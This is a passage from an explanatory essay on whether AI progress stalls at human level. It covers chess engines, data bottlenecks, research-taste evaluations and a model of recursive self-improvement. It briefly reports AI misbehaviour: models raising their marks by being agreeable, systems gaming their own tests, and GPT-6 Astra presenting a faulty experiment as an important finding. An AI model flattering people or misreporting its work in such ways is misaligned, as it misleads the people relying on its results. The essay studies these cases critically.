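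Suppose the network initially gives a quiet move a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, but the search finds that the move wins a piece and devotes 60 per cent of its visits to it. Training then moves the network's figure from 10 per cent towards 60. The next time a similar position arises, the network suggests the move at once, and the search can look further ahead. The loop gains strength where plain self-imitation does not, because the network always has something better than itself to copy and the rules check the results perfectly.

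AlphaZero began with random moves. It used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 to train the network, and after four hours it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. With a draw counted as half a point, it scored 64 out of 100, which implies a lead of 100 Elo.

Some chess enthusiasts objected that the match was unfair, partly because Stockfish had to spend exactly one minute on each move and could not save time for difficult positions. The objection casts doubt on the size of AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish, but not on its lead over people, since Stockfish was already far stronger than any human.

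During training, AlphaZero discovered and frequently played each of the 12 openings most popular with human players. It worked out on its own much of what people know about chess, and then went beyond it. The same program also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi, which is why the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats it as the first demonstration that one game-playing method can be both general and strong.

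If Anyone Builds It also uses the example of Go. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo trained extensively on human games and beat the best human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and became stronger still. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the comparison doesn't prove that human games were holding AlphaGo back, but it does show that a program can surpass the best human players without learning from human games.

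Volunteers soon reproduced the method in an open-source engine called Leela Chess Zero. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes 44 fast games between an early version, running on an ordinary gaming graphics card, and Tang, who holds the grandmaster title, the highest in chess. Tang won one, drew six and lost the rest.

Today's Stockfish, the strongest engine in the world, combines the two traditions. It searches over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. Its developers removed the last hand-written rules for judging positions in version 16.1, and a neural network now makes all of those judgements. For version 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, which had learned by playing itself.

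### Imitators that beat their teachers

AlphaZero avoided the limits of human data by not using any. Chess also gives researchers a clean way to test whether a model trained only on human games can surpass the people who played them.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board, and nobody told them the rules. Three models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. When the researchers made each model always play its most probable move, the first two reached about 1,500, which put the first model about 500 points above the best players it had learned from.

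Weak players blunder in different ways, so always choosing the most probable move filters out many of their errors. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, a model that plays each move as often as the players did cannot do better than the best of them.

Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Choosing the most probable move raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonable moves for most of the game and then making one terrible mistake.

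The third model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games lacked variety. In common positions, they found that players agreed more about what to play as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 players is not just random error. Players rated 1,500 often make the same mistakes as each other, and averaging cannot remove shared mistakes.

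Three models are too few to establish this explanation, and a small model that is not shown the board may have stalled near 1,500 for other reasons. Still, the experiment shows a ceiling that comes from a training method, not from the game. Averaging out amateurs' errors produced a model that played like a better amateur, while AlphaZero's search and self-play produced a player that no human can match. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

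### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

A chess engine might beat people just by calculating more and making fewer mistakes, without knowing anything about chess that they don't. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in the journal PNAS), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for knowledge that AlphaZero had and people lacked.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to plans. They kept a pattern only if another AI could learn it from examples and if it fit the activity produced by AlphaZero's own games better than the activity produced by human games. They then selected chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

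Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2,700 and 2,800, first tried to find the best move in some of these positions. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions before trying new ones based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44.

In one position, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that was sheltering its own king, because opening that side of the board would hurt the opponent more. The grandmaster had suggested attacking on the other side. After seeing AlphaZero's line, he called the pawn advance "not natural".

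Each player attempted only 12 or 16 positions per round, and the four together improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group that attempted both rounds without the lesson, and the second set of positions may have been easier. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are therefore only modest evidence that the players learned the concepts. But some of the best players alive missed three quarters of the moves in the first round, which fits their own comments that the ideas were new to them. People had studied chess intensively for centuries without discovering some good ideas, including ones they could understand once a machine had found them.

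### Shrinking gains and perfect play

Chess also provides good evidence for people who expect diminishing returns. In 2021 the chess-programming site Rebel published *Time odds matches*, in which engines played copies of themselves that had twice as much time. The table gives the Elo points gained from each doubling.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
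|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

Doubling an engine's thinking time is equivalent to doubling its computing speed. Each doubling added well over 100 points for the weakest of these engines, but the last two doublings together added fewer than 40 for the strongest.

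Much of this decline comes from draws. When one copy of Fruit had two seconds and the other had one, the copy with two seconds won about 48 games in 100 and lost 13. With the same time difference, the copy of Stockfish 14 with two seconds won about 13 and lost between 2 and 3, and the rest were draws. In games that had a winner, extra time if anything helped Stockfish more than Fruit. In a test that a user posted to the forum thread *Is it useful to use more than one core for stockfish?*, Stockfish 14.1 running on six processor threads played 1,000 games against itself running on one. The six-thread copy won 110 and lost none, but the other 890 were draws, so its lead was only 38 Elo points.

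Draws are common because, as far as anyone can tell, a game between two perfect players would end in a draw, so a player who makes no serious mistake cannot be beaten by anybody, however intelligent. Organisers of engine tournaments have to work around this. The final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in the winter of 2018–19 had 81 draws in 100 games, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The 2026 final had only 36, and Stockfish won it by 59 points to 41. Draws fell because of how the openings are chosen, not because engines defend less well. The engines now have almost no freedom to choose how a game begins, as My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) explains. The organisers pick openings that make a decisive result more likely, and use each one in a pair of games so that neither engine benefits.

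Felten's follow-up post, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), uses perfect play to argue that there must be a maximum rating. If a player makes only one error in every two games, even a perfect opponent can do no better than draw the games without an error. The player therefore scores at least half a point in half the games, or 25 per cent overall, which puts the perfect opponent at most about 200 points ahead. Felten cited research that placed perfect play at around 3,600 and thought AlphaZero was already near 3,500. He expected progress, at 50 points a year, to level off within a few years.

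Chess engine strength has not levelled off yet. On Rebel's list, Stockfish 14 from 2021 stood about 200 points above Stockfish 11, which came out two years after Felten's post. Versions 16, 17, 18 and 19 each gained between 44 and 50 points on the previous main version in the developers' own tests. Those figures are maximums, and matches between versions of the same engine can exaggerate an improvement. Even so, version 19 won more than three times as many pairs of games against version 18 as it lost. The developers also say that version 17 needs at most a sixth of the time version 14 took to find moves of about the same quality.

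Other estimates of the ceiling have been no more successful. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, Howey thought engines were slowing down near a rating limit somewhere above 3,500 and that AI in general might have such a limit. In *Doubling of time control*, a chess-programming forum post, Laskos calculated that extra time would stop helping at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, then withdrew some of his more general claims. Chess certainly has a ceiling, but even with exact rules and an excellent rating scale, people who tried to locate it from below put it too low or could not say where it was.

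### Would designing machines be like chess?

Felten mainly wanted to challenge Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Computing power and the efficiency of chess programs had both grown exponentially, yet chess ratings had risen only linearly. Designing better machines may be similar, with exponentially more intelligence bringing only linear improvements.

Felten supposed that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Raising intelligence from 1,000 units to 1,000,000 would then only double the speed of progress. After a time T, intelligence would have grown roughly in proportion to T × log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. He found it "very plausible" that machine design has returns like these, though he did not claim to know.

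Felten acknowledged that whether the trend is "linear" depends on the choice of scale. Elo could just as well have defined his ratings so that they predict results from the ratio between two numbers instead of the difference. Each player's new rating would be 10^(Elo/400), all the predictions would stay the same, and the straight line on Felten's graph would become an exponential curve growing by about a third every year. Felten defended the usual scale by pointing out that chess officials chose it and use it to divide players into classes of equal width. A commenter replied that games only show who is better than whom, so any numerical scale is arbitrary.

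The choice of scale makes a great difference to Felten's conclusion. On the ratio scale, a gain of 120 Elo points is a doubling of strength. An engine like Fruit gains about 120 points whenever its thinking time doubles, so its strength roughly doubles too. If machine design had returns like that, the speed of progress would be proportional to intelligence, and growth would be exponential. Stockfish 14 gained only 24 points from its last doubling of thinking time, or 15 per cent on the ratio scale. With returns like those, intelligence would grow in proportion to about T^1.25, which is close to what Felten expected. Chess therefore supports his conclusion on one scale, but on the ratio scale it does so only near the top of the game, where draws and perfect play leave little to gain. To know which part of chess resembles machine design, we would need to know how close today's AI is to the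 best possible AI.

Chess engines also never took part in the kind of loop Good described, because playing chess better doesn't make an engine better at writing chess engines. The improvements came from people and faster computers. The graph therefore shows how chess ability responded to growing inputs, and includes no case of that ability increasing the inputs.

Even if Felten is right that progress follows a straight line, that would not stop AI from passing human level. At 50 rating points a year, a chess engine goes from equality with the world champion to a 700-point lead in 14 years, and such steady progress was enough to end serious competition between people and machines.

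### Playing without a rook

Top chess engines easily beat people in normal games. In an odds game, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. The size of the head start a person needs against an engine gives a rough measure of the engine's superhuman skill in pieces rather than rating points.

The volunteers behind Leela have trained special networks for games in which the engine starts with less material than its opponent. According to the forum announcement *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, the grandmaster Awonder Liang, then rated 2,687, was the highest-rated player on record to play an engine that started without a knight. An extra knight is normally enough to win between strong players, but *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six.

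Leela has beaten grandmasters from the world's top 50 while playing without a rook, which is worth more than a knight. In blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, it won 39 of these games, drew 11 and lost 9. In another series, Leela gave up its queen, the most powerful piece, and the opponent gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, against opponents mostly one title below grandmaster. With slightly more time per move, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually beat it 20 points to 14, but nobody else managed even an equal score at that speed.

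People do much better with time to think. In November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played Leela at traditional tournament speed, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) lists 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses for Leela in the 31 games it began without a rook, against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. Leela performed like a player rated about 2,320 in those games. It had performed at about 2,910 in blitz with the same handicap, so the slower speed helped the human players by roughly 600 points.

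The Leela team estimates from these results that a match at tournament speed would be fair if the engine started without a rook against a player rated about 2,400, or without a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600. Extra skill therefore can't make up for every material disadvantage. A world-class player with an extra rook and a few hours to think should beat any engine, and a good club player with an extra queen probably would too. But the player must use the advantage almost perfectly. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some players lost with scores as high as 92.

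Odds games also show a skill that the theory of perfect play leaves out. When Leela starts without a rook, every move loses against perfect defence, but some moves are much harder for a person to answer. Leela keeps the position complicated until the opponent overlooks something, and the special networks made it far better at this than an ordinary engine. The team expects faster progress in odds games than in normal chess. The limit that perfect play sets on results against a perfect opponent does not apply to what a machine can gain from a human opponent's mistakes.

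### How far the analogy goes

Chess is a counterexample to the idea that AI naturally stops at human level. The best human rating reflects what people can achieve in a lifetime with a human brain, and nothing in the rules of the game sets a limit there. Programs that imitated human methods reached that level and passed it without stalling. AlphaZero started with only the rules and passed it within hours. Anyone who expects AI to stall near human level at some other activity needs a reason that applies to that activity and not to chess.

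Such reasons may exist, because chess suits machines unusually well. Its rules are fixed and complete, so a program can work out exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves, whereas a manager considering a reorganisation can't predict the result that way. Machines can also practise chess very quickly. AlphaZero's training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, almost 2.9 billion in total. A person studying one position every second, without sleeping, would need about 90 years to see that many. Feedback comes much more slowly in medicine, where a researcher testing whether a treatment prevents strokes has to wait to see which patients have them.

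The score is exact as well. AlphaZero could not improve its result by persuasion, whereas a model that learns from people's opinions of its work can improve its marks by being agreeable. AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the one that mastered chess could not play Go.

Like chess, formal mathematics has fixed rules and exact scoring, and is easy for an AI to practise, so AI's rapid progress in it in 2026 is roughly what the history of chess would suggest. Much of programming is similar. Negotiation, management and choosing which scientific question to work on are much less like chess, so its history gives little idea of how quickly AI could pass the best humans at them.

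## Skills that are missing from the training data

A chess program can train on a complete record of every game it plays, including who won, but most paid work produces neither a complete record nor a clear result. When a manager settles a dispute between two departments, nobody writes down the steps she took, and it may take months to see whether the settlement holds. A developer training a model to settle such disputes would have no examples for it to imitate and no checker to score its attempts.

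This is a better argument for a ceiling than the claim that AI can't surpass the people it learns from, because it doesn't treat human ability as a limit. On this view, AI will surpass people wherever it can practise but stay mediocre where it can't, which includes most of the economy.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Tom Davidson divides data shortages into three types in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). A developer may need more of the kind of data it already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or data on skills that its collection leaves out, such as operating factory machines (coverage).

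Quantity is the easiest limit on training data to measure. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* puts the stock of useful public human text at about 300 trillion tokens but gives no source. At three quarters of a word per token, someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 1.7 million years to finish it. But if a developer's training collection already held a tenth of the stock and kept doubling, it would exhaust the rest in a little over three doublings. Even if the true stock were twice as large, that would allow only one more doubling.

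AI companies can also buy data that isn't public. The same essay puts sales by outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, and AI companies' spending on data at over $100 billion a year by 2030. Davidson thinks the quantity of data will hardly matter once AI does the research, because he expects improvements that get the same ability from less data and compute, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

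How much data a skill requires also depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. People are far more sample-efficient than machines. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what Waymo needed for its driverless cars. A developer can therefore make up for scarce data with a better learning method, unless there are no data at all.

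### Getting better at its own tests

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the most developed form of the coverage argument. Reed considers a data centre where AI has taken over AI research but has little contact with the rest of the economy. He doubts that its AI would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease, design a tiny military drone or manage a very large company, though many people expect such a data centre to produce superintelligence within about a year.

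Reed starts from the premise that skill needs practice. If AI improved by becoming more generally intelligent, its abilities should rise together, yet models that outscore law graduates on the bar exam have lost at noughts and crosses. He thinks models are good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. As an example of how companies create that practice, he cites Mechanize, which builds simulated tasks for reinforcement learning and describes one engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure seen in a leading model.

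This premise is probably a little too strong. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire 2, a strategy video game released in 2026. Models have less information about it than about the original game, which came out nearly a decade earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still won 35 per cent of its games at the hardest setting, so some skill must have carried over from elsewhere. Top human players win about 95 per cent.

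Reed's second premise is that the data needed for practice mostly don't exist. He asks how good AI would be at programming if there had never been an internet, and guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other skills now lack data in the same way. Public code archives contain the work itself, whereas writing about negotiation contains advice and commentary. He compares training a model on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. The model can learn to give advice that looks good without learning to win.

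A model could learn about orbits from Tycho Brahe's journal because he recorded where the planets were. Nobody has kept a comparable record of thousands of business negotiations, so a model can't discover patterns in them that the negotiators missed.

The usual answer is that AI will become more sample-efficient. Reed replies that even an AI that needs only a thousandth as much data can't learn a skill from no data at all. He also doubts that sample efficiency has improved much so far, because many gains credited to better algorithms seem to have come from better data. Davidson agrees that this is plausible for a large fraction of the gains.

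Reed's arithmetic is right, but it matters less for jobs that people can learn by doing. A new employee often arrives with no record of how her colleagues work. She learns from instructions, general knowledge and a few months of mistakes. An AI that learned as efficiently would also need access to the job, but not a million recorded examples first.

Reed's fourth premise is that simulated practice can't replace that access, for two reasons. The first is that an AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether it is getting better at it. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. The second, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some of the necessary facts don't exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until they can buy it, so even an extremely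 intelligent simulator would have nothing to copy.

Unknown preferences limit people too. Human executives launch products that fail, and they can't see their customers' future choices any better than an AI can. Unknown preferences are a good reason to think no isolated mind could predict a market perfectly, but a weaker reason to expect AI to remain worse at it than a skilled human, since some of what executives know comes from past markets that left records.

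Reed concludes that an isolated AI would improve at its own tests without improving much at anything else. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He imagines a future Claude 8 trying to make Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. Claude 8 could raise Claude 9's score on a test of that ability, but only voters could show whether the ability had improved.

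Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and does not predict a permanent ceiling. He also thinks the world will almost certainly look very different within 50 years. But he expects superintelligence to arrive later than many people think, because companies will first have to collect data on how the economy works. They could do this by putting AI to work across the economy and recording what happens, or by recreating parts of the economy themselves, for instance by building factories and having the workers wear cameras.

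His argument is therefore strongest against a self-improvement loop that runs in isolation. AI companies already sell their models to many kinds of business, but those sales don't automatically give them data to train on. According to Forethought, the most successful sales pitch to businesses is currently a promise never to train on their data.

### Would a better learning method transfer?

In his reply, Davidson accepts that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole economy. He expects AI to first take over AI research, a field where the company can watch the work and test any change. The automated researchers would then look for a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people, and AI would use it to learn other jobs.

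The reply relies on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning algorithm. Engineers developed the transformer, the network design behind current language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savannah, and people now use the same ability to do string theory. Davidson expects a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks to work on most other jobs too.

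These examples show that learning algorithms can transfer, but Davidson's argument depends on them remaining sample-efficient when they do. A transformer that controls a robot still had to learn from robot data, and AlphaZero needed an enormous amount of practice at each game. The human brain is the best example of a learner that is both general and efficient, but it evolved in the physical world. Reed draws the opposite lesson from evolution, arguing that automated researchers could not tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on.

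Davidson proposes testing for transfer during development. Researchers would develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then try it on very different digital tasks, such as an online role-playing game or a government computer system, and on a few physical tasks. An algorithm that handled all of these would probably handle the next job too. The plan is sensible, and it would let experiments settle much of the disagreement. The sceptics in Transformer's article expect the move into the physical world to be the hardest step. They cite driverless cars, which have taken decades because each round of learning has to be safe as well as informative.

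Even a very efficient learner would need some data from each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience of that job within four months. Reed told Transformer that such projects would run into many small delays. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He thinks such delays could add several years.

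### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson also considers how missing data would affect AI research itself. He uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the best data developers can readily get from human experts or from things people have built. An example is an expert's step-by-step demonstration of how to design an experiment. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from.

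Until AI matches the best human data, developers can draw on knowledge that someone already has. To go further, AI has to produce better data than any that exists. It might think about a problem for a long time and train its successor on the result, or set tasks that require better software than anyone has written. Davidson thinks this will work because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. On this view, the quality of human data does not cap AI's capabilities, but he expects a one-time slowdown when AI passes that level. He adds that data in many fields are already close to it. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

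AI's own inventions create another problem, which Davidson calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of tutorials, answers and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement for the transformer, the only writing about it will be AI's own. Models with poor sample efficiency will learn little from a handful of papers, so AI could fall behind human researchers on the techniques it invented, even if it matches them on older ones. It could generate millions of examples of the new technique in use, but this takes work, and models often learn less well from purely synthetic data than from a mixture that includes human writing.

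Davidson thinks the missing data will slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. Every new paradigm arrives without human writing about it, so each step takes longer by roughly the same proportion. If each step would otherwise have been quicker than the last, it still will be.

We can test this inference with invented numbers. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and, without data problems, each later step takes three quarters as long as the one before. The table gives the length of each step in months.

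| Effect of missing data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Every step takes 50 per cent longer | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Steps take 50 per cent longer from step 2 onwards | 12 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| The cost compounds, multiplying the time by 1.5, then 1.5², and so on | 18 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 25.6 |

With a constant slowdown factor, each step still takes three quarters as long as the last, as Davidson says. If the slowdown begins at the second step, progress slows before it speeds up again, and an observer in the middle of that step might think AI had reached its ceiling. In this example, progress never accelerates if the slowdown factor grows by a third or more at every step.

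So the inference is valid if the extra work stays roughly constant. The paradigm tax may well stay constant, and it might even disappear, because a model that learned as efficiently as a person would need only a short write-up to learn a technique. The work of producing better data is less predictable. Checking a program or a proof can still take fairly little work as the problems get harder, but nobody knows whether that is also true of judging which line of research is worth a year's effort. Producing data by thinking for longer also uses compute, and Davidson accepts that a shortage of compute could stop the acceleration.

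He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the phase that begins when AI can contribute as much to AI research as people do, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation. He thinks data problems might also significantly delay the start of this phase, partly because there are few records of good research judgement. He guesses that within a year of the end of this phase, AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries.

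Davidson and Reed come closest to agreeing about the early delay. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds reinforcement-learning environments for AI companies, told Transformer that this work depends heavily on scarce experts. His company's environments train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, so it needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire.

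### Measuring research judgement

Research taste is the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. It is a useful test of the coverage argument because the self-improvement loop needs it and published papers usually leave out the options that researchers rejected. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

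In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models could choose experiments well. They wrote eight new AI research problems, such as how best to select data for training a language model. The model under test described experiments, a separate AI programmer carried them out, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The model had 40 hours of computing on one AI chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same AI programmer under the same limits.

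The study compared how much computing Claude Opus 5.5 and the experts needed to reach the same score. If an expert's best result took 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem. This is a harder standard than beating any single expert, since different people produced the best attempts. The figure is imprecise because there were so few problems, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

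The efficiency with which the leading models reach a good result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

These results count against the strictest version of Reed's first premise. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training directly for this skill, and that it may have improved as a by-product of general progress. But they chose problems with quick and reliable scoring, which Reed thinks most work lacks. On four of the problems, they also tested models without the scores or the scoring method. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts always had scores. Still, a drop is what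 we would expect if much of the skill depended on having a way to check the work.

The test gives no evidence of deep originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found no major component that was new to the research literature. Most solutions were known recipes or new combinations of known parts. But the human experts' solutions all fell into the same categories, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much. The models did have one clear weakness compared with the best experts. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an apparent improvement was luck.

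AI has done less well at the ordinary work of a research organisation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 tasks based on the work of Epoch AI's staff, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt without help. The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

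In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low. As a result, 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, which GPT-6 Astra reported as an important finding about those models' abilities. A competent researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. The models generally did better at well-defined tasks such as programming than at tasks that required judgement.

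A further test in November included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

But a model's failure to meet an employer's standard is not evidence of a ceiling. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

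Some research judgements can't be checked against a score, even later. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody was going to carry out the proposals, so the right answer was whichever one experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

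The margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When the two proposals addressed different research questions, Fable 5's choices matched the researchers' 69 per cent of the time. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests, scored close to chance, which suggests that general progress does not reliably improve this kind of judgement.

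People found the judgements difficult as well. The researchers' preferences agreed only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed their reasons. Baig and colleagues raised that to 68 per cent by having the researchers talk through their disagreements and then keeping only the judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score raised it further. Besides being scarce, reliable training data for this skill therefore take a lot of experts' time to produce, because several experts have to work on each example and many examples turn out to be unusable.

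One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* was unsure whether research taste learned on problems with checkable answers would carry over to problems without them. If it doesn't, self-improving AI could become much better at making models more capable before it became good at choosing which safety research to do.

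## Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down

Missing data and weak research judgement could slow the self-improvement loop, but other parts might speed up enough to compensate. Each improvement makes AI a better researcher but leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Economists have studied this balance in other industries for decades, and some now apply the same methods to AI.

### Measuring the strength of the loop

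*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the paper's version, research improves algorithmic efficiency, or A. If a new training method needs half as much compute to reach the same level of ability, A has doubled. As a rough illustration, the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

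The strength of the loop depends on three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same.

- **The direct effect of A on further progress.** When algorithms are 1 per cent better, researchers may improve them faster because ideas build on one another, or slower because the easy ideas have run out.
- **The effect of A on capability.** This is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms get 1 per cent better and training compute stays the same.
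- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which research speeds up when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable.

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The last two effects therefore form a chain, whose strength is their product. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs if

direct effect + (effect of capability on research × effect of A on capability) > 1.

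The threshold is 1 because A's growth rate falls unless the monthly gain in A rises by at least the same percentage as A. If A rises by 1 per cent and the amount researchers add to it each month then rises by only 0.9 per cent, the monthly gain is larger than before but is a slightly smaller percentage of A, so growth has slowed.

In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.3, and a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable. If each extra 1 per cent of capability speeds up research by 1.2 per cent, the total is 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and progress slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 1.2 rises to 1.5, the total is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.05, and progress speeds up.

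In industries from farming to chipmaking, the direct effect is well below 1, which is why steady progress has required ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI have found the same when they leave out AI's own contribution. Any self-sustaining acceleration will therefore have to come through the chain. In this model, the total could be below 1 even if AI did all the research, so machines that can design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow.

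### Losing pace without reaching a ceiling

It would be easy to conclude that AI must stall if the total is below 1, but that doesn't follow. Let A start at 1 and grow at the rate A^0.9, which corresponds to a total of 0.9. After a time t,

A = (1 + 0.1t)^10.

This never stops rising. The table compares it with totals of 1 and 1.05, with all three starting at the same pace. If A triples in a year at that pace, one unit of time is about 11 months.

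| Total effect | A after 1 unit | After 5 units | After 10 units | After 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 | 9,537 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 | 3.3 million |
| 1.05 | 2.8 | 315 | 1.05 million | 1.1 trillion |

With a total of 0.9, the percentage growth rate halves after 10 units, but algorithms are a thousand times as efficient as at the start. With a total of 1.05, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 20 units. No physical system can reach that, so the total would have to fall at some point, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that acceleration now would not imply acceleration forever. After one unit, the three paths are still almost the same.

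Capability rises much more slowly than efficiency. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of capability, is calculated by Epoch AI from many benchmarks. Models have gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and better algorithms should have the same effect as more compute. At that rate, the path with a total of 0.9 would add 45 points in the first 10 units of time, another 45 in the next 20, and another 45 in the 40 after that. An observer might reasonably say that progress had nearly stopped, but AI would not have hit a ceiling.

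Capability reaches a real ceiling only if better algorithms stop increasing it. The effect of A on capability would then be zero, so the chain would contribute nothing. In the invented example, only the direct effect of 0.3 would remain. Researchers could keep making algorithms more efficient, but that would only make AI of the same ability cheaper to train.

### Where the loop could weaken

The elasticities can change as AI improves. A likely reason for them to fall is a shortage of something that better AI can't replace.

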